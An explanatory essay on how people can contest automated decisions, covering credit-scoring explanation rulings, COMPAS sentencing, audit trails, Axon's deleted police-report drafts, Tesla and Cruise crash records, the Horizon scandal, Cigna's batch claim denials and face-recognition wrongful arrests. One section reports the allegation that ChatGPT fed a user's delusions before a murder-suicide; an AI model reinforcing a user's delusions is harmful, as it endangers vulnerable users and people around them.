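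The Austrian authority applied the same reasoning to KSV1870, holding that the agency had itself subjected the man to an unlawful automated decision by calculating and sending the score. It accepted go green energy's automated check as necessary for entering into a contract, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* explains. But it ordered both companies to give him a full explanation within four weeks, so neither could refer him to the other. By then he had threatened to sue over incorrect data, and KSV1870 had rechecked his score by hand and given him a better one.

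### The developer claims a trade secret

KSV1870 also argued that its method of calculation was a trade secret. Developers often make this argument, and it succeeded in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Supreme Court of Wisconsin case with much more at stake than an energy contract.

Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a risk assessment from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS used Loomis's criminal file and an interview to rate him from one to ten on his risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general, and of reoffending violently. It rated him as high risk on all three.

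The background report warned that the scores should not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited them anyway as factors in deciding the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. Loomis got eleven years, six in prison and five under supervision.

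Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on three grounds. Northpointe would not disclose how COMPAS weighed the factors, so he could not check that the court had sentenced him on accurate information. The scores described groups of offenders, but he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case. COMPAS also took his sex into account. His expert witness testified that a judge using COMPAS didn't even know whether it was comparing a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

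The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected Loomis's challenge. Earlier cases had established that a defendant must be able to see and answer the information behind his sentence. The court found that Loomis had been able to do this, because he and the judge had the same copy of the assessment. It listed 21 questions and answers, one of which showed that police had arrested him 12 times. He could have corrected any wrong answers or argued that other facts made the scores inaccurate.

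A score can be wrong even when the data behind it is right. Loomis could check that COMPAS had the right number of arrests, but not how much each arrest counted or whether it should count that much. Because the method was secret, the two sides also could not agree on how the program used sex. Loomis thought it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court held that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate, without establishing which side was right.

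The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. A judge who considers the scores must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each background report with a COMPAS assessment must also include written warnings that the developer keeps the weighting secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest they rate too many minority offenders as high risk, that nobody has yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that it was not developed for sentencing.

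These conditions made little difference to Loomis. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the scores had never come up. The warnings may make later judges more cautious, but a judge who reads that the scores may be too high for minority offenders still can't tell whether the score in front of her is too high, or by how much.

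The Supreme Court judges didn't understand the program either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the program's history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving a reason. Abrahamson called this a mistake, because the court "needed all the help it could get".

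### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the courts call CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by a firm now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which decided she wasn't creditworthy.

CK went to the data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B appealed, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It then gave her no further information. When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying D&B had already told her enough. She sued again, and in 2022 the Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR requires.

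By then the Vienna court had noticed that the explanation CK received did not match the decision. The information D&B had given her, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good, yet the assessment for the phone company had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) that this is a right to an explanation, because nobody can contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. D&B had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that CK could tell which of her personal data it had used and how. It also had to explain why the real assessment differed from the one it had shown her.

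The explanation must be short and clear. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different personal data would have changed the result. This kind of counterfactual explanation might not reveal a mistake in her record, but the GDPR also gives CK access to the data themselves, so she could look for one separately.

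The judges ruled that a company can't decide for itself whether to withhold an explanation to protect a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The judges found this incompatible with the GDPR because it decided the outcome in advance, without weighing the interests in each case.

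The judgment sent CK's dispute back to Vienna, and Austrian courts have since applied it in other people's cases. On 28 May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled on a complaint that another person had filed against a credit agency in December 2018. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025) reports that the agency had claimed a trade secret without specifying what was secret, and had withheld the information despite repeated requests. The court rejected the claim and ordered a proper explanation within four weeks. The agency had said that it held no specific scoring data, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent out scores for this person in 2016 and 2018, both indicating very good credit.

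In November 2025 the same court found that a credit agency should have disclosed the statistical criteria behind a man's score. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that finding on 11 June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. It held that general economic statistics are not personal data merely because an agency feeds them into a scoring formula. This is a reasonable reading of "personal data", but people may need those statistics as well as their own records to recalculate their scores.

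### Is there a good case for secrecy?

One argument for secrecy is that people would game the system. If a bank published the signs of fraud that its software looks for, fraudsters would avoid them. This argument is strong when applied to fraud detection, but weak when applied to factors that people can't change. COMPAS relied largely on criminal history, and Loomis could not have changed his 12 arrests even if he had known how much each one counted. Disclosure would also encourage some changes that lenders should welcome, such as paying bills on time.

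Disclosure can also reveal other people's private information. The expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should see a list of scores that D&B had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She needed the list to check that D&B had described the rule correctly. But the people on it had not agreed to share their credit scores with her.

Developers also keep their formulas secret to stop competitors from copying years of work, and without some protection they might not develop the formulas at all. The value of the secret varies, though. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that is right, a competitor could have matched COMPAS without seeing it, and Northpointe's customers had more to learn from disclosure than its rivals did.

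Outsiders can still run some checks on a secret program. The news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores for 10,000 defendants in Florida and concluded that the program was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk than white ones. Northpointe disputed this. Such studies can show that a program makes too many mistakes about some group, but a particular defendant can't learn from them whether his own score was wrong.

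None of the arguments for secrecy justifies keeping the information from a court, because a judge won't exploit the formula to get a loan, disclose other people's credit scores or start a rival company. The EU's approach therefore removes the excuse for telling nobody, and it would have been a clear improvement on what happened to Loomis.

Disclosing evidence only to a court has a serious weakness, however, because the person with the most reason to look for a mistake still can't see it. The court may not know what to look for, and the Vienna judges had to appoint an expert. Regulators are also short of time. The Datenschutzbehörde's *Newsletter Nr. 02/25* (2025) warned that delays in handling complaints were unavoidable, and that the authority would open investigations on its own initiative only if it had a concrete suspicion of a serious violation.

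EU law already has a better arrangement for lawsuits over stolen trade secrets. The judge can restrict secret documents to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers, and everyone in the group must keep the secret. In a dispute over a score, this would allow an expert working for the rejected person to test the formula without publishing it. The judgment in CK's case leaves room for this, since a court may pass on some or all of the protected information after weighing the interests.

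### What would CK need to check the decision?

An organisation can overcome all these obstacles and still send an explanation that is too general to use. D&B told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". That may have been true, but she couldn't check it. Two equally weighted factors can add very different amounts to a score, depending on their values, and she didn't know what values D&B had assigned to her address or age.

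The Austrian authority's order to KSV1870 and go green energy demanded much more. They had to disclose the specific personal data behind the score and the mathematical principles of the calculation, explain how each piece of data affected the result, and describe what the score could mean for a contract, all in terms an average person could understand.

The expert in CK's case wanted her to have the formula too, whereas the EU judges worried that a formula would mean nothing to most people. The two demands are compatible. CK could get a short explanation in plain language, and someone able to do the calculation could get the formula, under a duty of secrecy if necessary. Combining the expert's list with the authority's requirements gives roughly the following:

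| What the explanation contains | Who has it | What it would let CK check |
|---|---|---|
| The personal data used, such as her date of birth and address | D&B | Whether the entries are correct |
| The result that D&B sent to the phone company | Both companies | Whether it matches the good score she was shown |
| The formula, the value assigned to each entry, and the range of entries that get the same value | D&B | Whether her own data produce that result |
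| The results that lead the phone company to refuse a contract | Phone company | Whether the score alone decided the matter |
| Other people's scores from the same period | D&B | Whether D&B really used the formula it described |

CK could check the first two items herself in a few minutes, and the second would have revealed the contradiction that the courts took years to notice. The ranges matter because a small difference can move someone into another band. If D&B assigned one value to everyone aged 18 to 25 and a higher one from 26, she could lose the contract because of a wrong year of birth.

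Only the last item requires other people's data, which could go to the court or an expert with the names removed. If two people with identical entries received different scores under what D&B said was the same formula, D&B's description of the formula was wrong or incomplete.

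## What records are left when a decision is disputed?

CK could check D&B's formula only if D&B had kept the data behind her assessment. Anyone who disputes a decision depends in the same way on an audit trail, the stored record from which someone can reconstruct the decision afterwards. Suppose a bank's software reads loan applications and recommends whether to approve them, and a loan officer makes the final decision. To reconstruct a refusal a year later, an investigator would need:

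- the application, and every record or document the software looked up, as they stood on that day
- the exact version of the model and its settings, such as the bank's instructions, the score below which it recommends a refusal, and how much randomness it allows
- the model's complete output, before anyone edited it
- what the loan officer saw on her screen, what she changed, and what she decided
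- the time of each step

Timestamps show whether the bank employee spent ten minutes on the file or four seconds. In the Austrian energy case, two emails sent within a minute helped prove that no human had taken part. The bank also needs a record of what was on the employee's screen, because she may have seen only a red warning and none of the model's reasons.

### Why not just run the system again?

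A bank that kept only the application may not be able to recover the rest by running it through the software again. The vendor may have replaced the model since then, possibly under the same product name, and the data may have changed too. In the earlier example, the imaginary lender's formula approves the applicant once the lender corrects her record. Unless the lender kept the old entry, nothing in its files shows why it turned her down.

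Language models add another difficulty, because they usually pick each word partly at random. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of answering "reject" to a CV and a 30 percent chance of answering "interview". If it rejects the candidate and a second run produces "interview", this doesn't show that the first answer was a malfunction or that anyone tampered with the file. Longer texts hardly ever come out the same twice. Even if the model had a 99 percent chance of repeating each word, its chance of repeating a 300-word report exactly would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

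An operator can switch off the randomness so that the model always picks the most probable word. Rastogi got identical choices every time this way, but used small open models, which anyone can store unchanged. Commercial services process many customers' requests together, and the grouping can affect the order in which the computer adds up numbers. Because the computer rounds as it goes, a different order can produce a slightly different total. If two words are almost equally probable, that difference may be enough to change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may then change too.

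An expert can still test what influenced a decision by rerunning the original model enough times to account for its randomness. But reruns cannot establish what the model actually wrote when the decision was made; that requires a record saved at the time.

### Axon's disappearing drafts

Axon, a company that sells body cameras to the police, designed a product called Draft One that doesn't save the AI's original draft of a police report. Draft One uses a variant of ChatGPT to write the draft from the audio of an officer's camera, with gaps in brackets for the officer to fill in. The officer corrects the draft, signs a statement that she has reviewed it, and pastes the text into her department's records. When she closes the window, the draft disappears. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated the product in 2025 using police records and Axon's manuals,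 and found that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report the officer had written and which came from the AI.

This could matter to a defendant. People often say "yeah" just to show they are listening, and the software might mistake it for agreement or even a confession. The software also processes only the audio, so if a report says that a suspect made a threatening gesture, the officer may have seen it or the model may have guessed it from the conversation. The only way to find out is to rely on the officer's memory, and she has a reason to blame the software if the statement is false.

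Axon deliberately doesn't save the AI's drafts of police reports written with Draft One. Its product manager for generative AI told a roundtable that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors. A colleague added that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, while a Draft One report has two, the officer and the AI. EFF has the better argument, because only the Draft One report needs its earlier draft to show who wrote what.

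Axon's log shows when an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings, but it contains none of the text. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't even list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it requires a disclosure in each report and could search for the product's name. Axon tracks which reports use Draft One, as it told police in Frederick, Colorado, who were struggling to answer a journalist's request.

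In October 2025 California became the first state to require police to disclose their use of generative AI in reports, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the law, SB 524, also makes departments keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the official report, and record who used the AI and which footage it drew on. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, said in a California State Senate press release that police narratives too often become "the default truth", even when they contain errors.

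An earlier version of the bill, published by the California Legislature (2025), would have required the program to keep every change to the draft and identify who made it. The Assembly narrowed these requirements, according to the bill analysis *Law enforcement agencies* (2025). The first draft is still the most valuable part of the record, since a defence lawyer can compare it with the final report and see whether the draft mentioned the threatening gesture. But the California Legislature defines the first draft as the "initial" text produced solely by AI, so if an officer generates a report twice, the department can apparently discard the second attempt. Researchers may not see any of the drafts because, as EFF points out, California exempts police narratives from public disclosure.

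### Tesla's missing crash data

A complete record may be useless to the person who needs it if the other side in the dispute has the only copy. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Two people were standing next to the SUV: Naibel Benavides Leon, who died, and Dillon Angulo, who survived.

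Her family and Angulo sued Tesla. They needed the data the car had recorded to find out what Autopilot had detected before the crash, but Tesla said it could not find the data. They hired a forensic expert, who recovered it. Tesla then said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there. Even if that is true, a family without the money for an expert would have had to accept the company's first answer.

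In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside, but in February 2026 she ruled that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Nobody can say how much the recovered data influenced the jurors. Trust in the company also came up several times during the trial, though, and the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

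Tesla's appeal is pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists a 9 July brief in which a business coalition urges the court to throw out the verdict. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia made the same request that day. If the verdict stands, they want the court to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensatory damages, so the limit would be about $128 million.

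### What Cruise left out

Regulators often rely on a company's own summary of its records. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (Local News Matters, *Cruise fined $500K for filing false report about driverless car*, 2024).

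Cruise had video of its car dragging the woman, but it left the dragging out of its reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The dragging was the part of the accident for which the software was most clearly to blame. A reader of the reports would have concluded that a human driver had caused the accident and that the Cruise car had merely failed to avoid the woman.

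The penalties came from four authorities over about a year:

| Date | Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspension of Cruise's driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine |

NHTSA fined Cruise for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Cruise also faced a more serious criminal charge for providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits Submitting False Report*. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case in return for a fine, cooperation with further investigations and annual reports. They gave Cruise credit for promptly investigating itself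 and offering to cooperate, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

The fines total about $2.1 million, which is not much for a subsidiary of General Motors. The suspension probably hurt more, because Cruise could no longer run driverless cars in the state. This is still one of the better examples of accountability, since several authorities established what the company had concealed and each imposed a consequence. They could do so because the video survived. A regulator could avoid depending on the company's honesty by requiring the raw recording with every crash report.

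### A dead man's conversations

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His family says that ChatGPT had fed his delusions in the preceding weeks. Adams's estate has sued OpenAI in a California state court, and Soelberg's estate has sued it in federal court. Soelberg had posted videos of some of his conversations with the chatbot, so his family knows part of what it wrote. Adams's estate says in its complaint that OpenAI has declined to provide the full chat history.

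OpenAI asked the federal court to throw out the suit brought on behalf of Soelberg's estate, arguing that two cases about the same deaths was "forum shopping", or looking for the friendliest court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that Judge Richard Seeborg rejected this argument on 13 April 2026. The case can proceed, but the ruling doesn't settle who may read the conversations.

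OpenAI argued in an unrelated copyright case that handing over chats violates its users' privacy. In May 2025 the court ordered it to preserve all of ChatGPT's output, including conversations that users wanted to delete. Judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order that June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The court later ordered OpenAI to give its opponents 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that the court gave too little weight to the privacy of users uninvolved in the lawsuit and overlooked a much less intrusive alternative.

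In January 2026 OpenAI lost that argument too. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) argues more generally that if a company searches its own records and hands over only the results, the other side can't tell whether the search was complete or test its own ideas.

OpenAI's privacy argument was reasonable in the copyright case, which involved millions of strangers' conversations. It is much weaker against Soelberg's estate, which wants only the conversations of one dead man. Removing his name would also defeat the purpose, because the families need to know what ChatGPT told him. The conversations may still mention other living people, and Soelberg might not have wanted his relatives to read them. A judge could address both problems by letting the lawyers read the conversations in confidence first.

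Courts don't always order disclosure. In June 2026 a New York state judge blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because the user had been preparing for a lawsuit, and the law protects such preparations from the opposing side (The Law Reporters, *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*, 2026). In that case a living user's opponent wanted the user's research, whereas Soelberg's estate represents the user himself.

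### When the law presumes that the computer was right

When nobody can produce the record, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. This put hundreds of subpostmasters, who ran local post offices in Britain, at a great disadvantage in court. The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, which was ordinary software rather than AI, wrongly showed money missing from their branches. The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, charged them with theft and false accounting.

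Until the end of the 1990s, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed computer records as evidence only if the party using them showed that the computer had worked properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing this rule in 1997. The Post Office had supported the change, calling the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage*.

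Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant can show that the computer may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was not. In principle the defendant has to show little, but subpostmasters saw only what Horizon displayed in their own branches, while the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of faults.

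Convictions of subpostmasters and their staff averaged six a year before Horizon. Between 1999 and 2015 there were reportedly more than 900, or over fifty a year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In 2019 a group of subpostmasters won a High Court case establishing that computer errors had caused shortfalls. In May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute.

The presumption made these prosecutions easier because it let the Post Office leave out evidence it would otherwise have needed. It contributed to miscarriages of justice, including the Horizon scandal, according to the explanatory statement of a House of Lords amendment reproduced in Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*. But abolishing the presumption would not by itself have given defendants the fault records.

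The problem is worse when the records are gone. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture. When Lord Beamish first raised the convictions based on it, the Post Office said it had no information about the system, and campaigners had to piece together how it worked. By March 2026 the first of these cases, in which the convicted person had already died, was on its way to the Court of Appeal. The Post Office was opposing the appeal, as Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in a debate published by Parallel Parliament.

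In the same debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti proposed replacing the presumption. Her amendment would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Citing a letter from the minister, Lord Arbuthnot said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and that their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt". Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the government promised to change the courts' procedural rules.

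So far this has produced little. On 1 May 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record the committee's worry about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the changes as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for hearsay evidence, so they would not abolish the presumption. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, did not include them.

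The committee's worry is a good objection to bringing back section 69, which today might require prosecutors to vouch for every text message. It is a weaker objection to Chakrabarti's proposal, under which most evidence would go unchallenged. The researchers at PROBabLE Futures (2025) suggest limiting the burden another way, by scrutinising complex probabilistic systems most closely and regulated, rule-based devices least. They would also make the prosecution prove that software is reliable.

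Either reform would change which records organisations have reason to keep. Courts presume that software works, so a missing fault log harms the defendant. If the prosecution had to prove the software was reliable, it might lose the case because the log was missing. But defendants would still need evidence to support a challenge, and Baroness Kidron asked how a person could contest a glitch "without having proper access to the system". The minister has promised new rules, but her question is still unanswered.

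### Privacy, cost and legal exposure

Organisations have legitimate reasons not to keep everything. Stored chats can leak, and people confide in chatbots about their health and marriages. OpenAI routinely keeps tens of billions of conversations, so the 20 million in the copyright case were a tiny sample. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), from the law firm Duane Morris, advises companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. A company could then preserve the conversations of one man who has died without keeping all the chats that other users had deleted.

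An audit trail adds less privacy risk at a bank or police department, which already holds most of the sensitive information. A bank, for example, keeps the loan application whether or not it also stores the model's recommendation. Either kind of institution can restrict access to the trail and log everyone who opens it.

Text costs much less to store than video. If each of Palm Beach County's 3,000 reports ran to 1,000 words, all the first drafts would take up about 18 megabytes, as much as a few phone photos. A car company can't keep all the video from every journey, but it can have its cars save the minute around each crash. Some of the most useful items, such as the model's version number and the time of each step, take up almost no space.

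Legal exposure is a harder objection to answer, because the organisation worries that the record will help the challenger. Axon's customers would have fewer disclosure problems if nobody could compare the drafts with the reports. American courts can sometimes tell jurors to assume that evidence a party deliberately destroyed would have hurt its case, but generally only if the party had a duty to keep it. Before a law like California's, a police department that had never saved its drafts would usually have had no such duty. Records can also protect the people who keep them. An officer accused of inventing a confession could use the first draft to show that the software had added it, though she would then have to explain why she signed the report.

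An organisation that doesn't want to hand over its records in advance can still prove later that it hasn't altered them. It calculates a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits even one character, and deposits the code with a regulator or another outsider. The outsider can't learn the file's contents from the code. In a dispute, a court can calculate the fingerprint again and compare it with the deposited code. This would show that a company had edited a log after a crash, but it can't recover a deleted file.

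How long a record is kept should depend on how long the decision can hurt someone. A phone company could reasonably delete the details of a refused contract after a few years. The subpostmasters needed evidence about Horizon up to twenty years after their convictions, and with a short retention period it would have been gone long before anyone believed them. California's rule for first drafts avoids this by requiring a department to keep the draft for as long as it keeps the official report.

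## Do human reviewers and appeals correct the system?

The records of a disputed decision help only if someone reads them and can change the result. As safeguards, organisations that automate decisions usually have a person sign off on the software's output before it takes effect and let anyone who objects appeal afterwards.

Either way, the reviewer needs time to examine the case and information beyond the software's output, because rereading a score can't reveal that the data behind it are wrong. She must also have the authority to overrule the software without suffering for it, for example by missing a productivity target. An appeal also requires the person affected to find out about the decision and think it worth challenging.

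A reviewer with all of this may still defer too readily to the software, a tendency called automation bias. Reviewers may trust the computer's output over other evidence, or overlook a problem because the computer didn't flag it. A loan officer who sees a red warning on her screen may read an ordinary gap in the applicant's employment as confirming the warning. Training may reduce this bias, but only when reviewers can see the file.

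An organisation can check its reviewers by comparing how often they overrule the software with how often the software is wrong. If the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases and reviewers overrule it in 0.1 percent, they catch at most one mistake in fifty. The organisation can also slip cases with known errors into the reviewers' work, as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons.

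### Sixty thousand denials a month

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It is essentially a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness, so it is much simpler than most AI. When a claim doesn't match the list, a computer marks it for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so one of Cigna's medical directors signs the denial.

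ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated these signatures in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. At five minutes per claim, this would have taken her about five years of full-time work.

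Former employees said the doctors approved denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna sent the doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed the system, said PxDx cases are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and said reviewing each one by hand would add to the cost of medicine.

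Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Patients sued the company in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. The company said its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the relevant coverage policy, and can work quickly because the policies already reflect the medical research. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

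Cigna has a point that confirming a mismatch shouldn't take long if the policy is sound and the code is right. But a doctor who sees only the code can't notice that it is wrong, or that the patient has an unusual condition the policy doesn't account for. Her review could make a difference in those cases, since a computer can compare two codes without her.

In March 2025, the judge dismissed the patients' claim for the benefits themselves. He let some of them argue that Cigna had breached its duty to act in members' interests, and that California law requires a licensed physician to decide what is medically necessary. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), three of the six patients could not pursue these arguments because a Cigna medical officer stated that their claims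 had never gone through PxDx, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. Another patient had received a letter about PxDx but said he learned what the system did only from ProPublica's article.

The two sides were still gathering evidence in May 2026, according to the *Order to Extend Interim Discovery Deadlines* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2026). The court had not yet ruled on whether the reviews were lawful.

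### The arrest of Robert Williams

Reviewers can also go wrong when they have plenty of time. According to EFF, after someone stole watches from a Detroit store, police ran a blurry still from the surveillance video through face recognition software. Such software compares a face with a database of photographs and returns the most similar ones, so it can suggest someone even if the thief isn't in the database. In this case it suggested Robert Williams, a black man who lived in a Detroit suburb.

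Police showed a witness a lineup that included Williams's photograph. In January 2020 they arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours in an overcrowded, dirty cell, according to Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest resulting from a false face recognition match.

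People had nominally checked the software's suggestion twice, once in the lineup and again when the police decided to arrest Williams. But the lineup was not independent evidence, because the software had picked Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and a witness was likely to see the same resemblance whether or not he was guilty. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, calls this a "rigged lineup" in its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024). The police lacked evidence unrelated to his face, such as where he had been at the time of the theft.

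Williams sued the detective, the police chief and the city, and they settled in June 2024. Detroit paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, without admitting liability. The police also agreed to new rules:

- Detectives may not hold a lineup on the strength of a face recognition match alone. They need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime.
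- A match plus a lineup identification is never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document the other evidence, and two supervisors must approve the request.
- The lineup may not use the photograph that the software matched. Witnesses see one photograph at a time, report how confident they are, and don't learn that software suggested anyone.
- For each search, police must record the quality of the image and how many other photographs of the suspect were in the database but did not come up as a match.
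- If prosecutors charge anyone in the case, they must receive these records, which may then reach the defence.

Requiring a count of the other photographs of a matched person is useful because a defence lawyer can understand what it shows without knowing anything about the algorithm. If the database holds six pictures of a man and the software matches only one, the resemblance may come from the lighting or the angle rather than his face.

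The police also had to audit every case since 2017 in which they had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, and tell prosecutors if they found no independent evidence. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The agreement is a much better safeguard than a general instruction to keep a human involved, because it specifies what a reviewer must find before approving an arrest. But it covers only one city, and it came more than four years after the arrest that led to it.

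By June 2026, face recognition had been linked to more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* notes that three of the known cases were in Detroit and that all three people were black. The true number is probably higher, partly because a suspect may never learn that police used the software. Williams's lawyer Phil Mayor also told reporters that people arrested this way often face strong pressure to plead guilty. Those who do are unlikely to be counted as wrongfully arrested.

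In September 2026 a Tennessee grandmother sued for $10 million after spending six months in detention over bank thefts in North Dakota (ABC News, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*, 2026). She alleges that the police treated a facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest, without any corroborating evidence (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026).

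### Who takes the blame when the check fails?

In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, and on 6 November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer the immunity that often protects American officials from personal liability.

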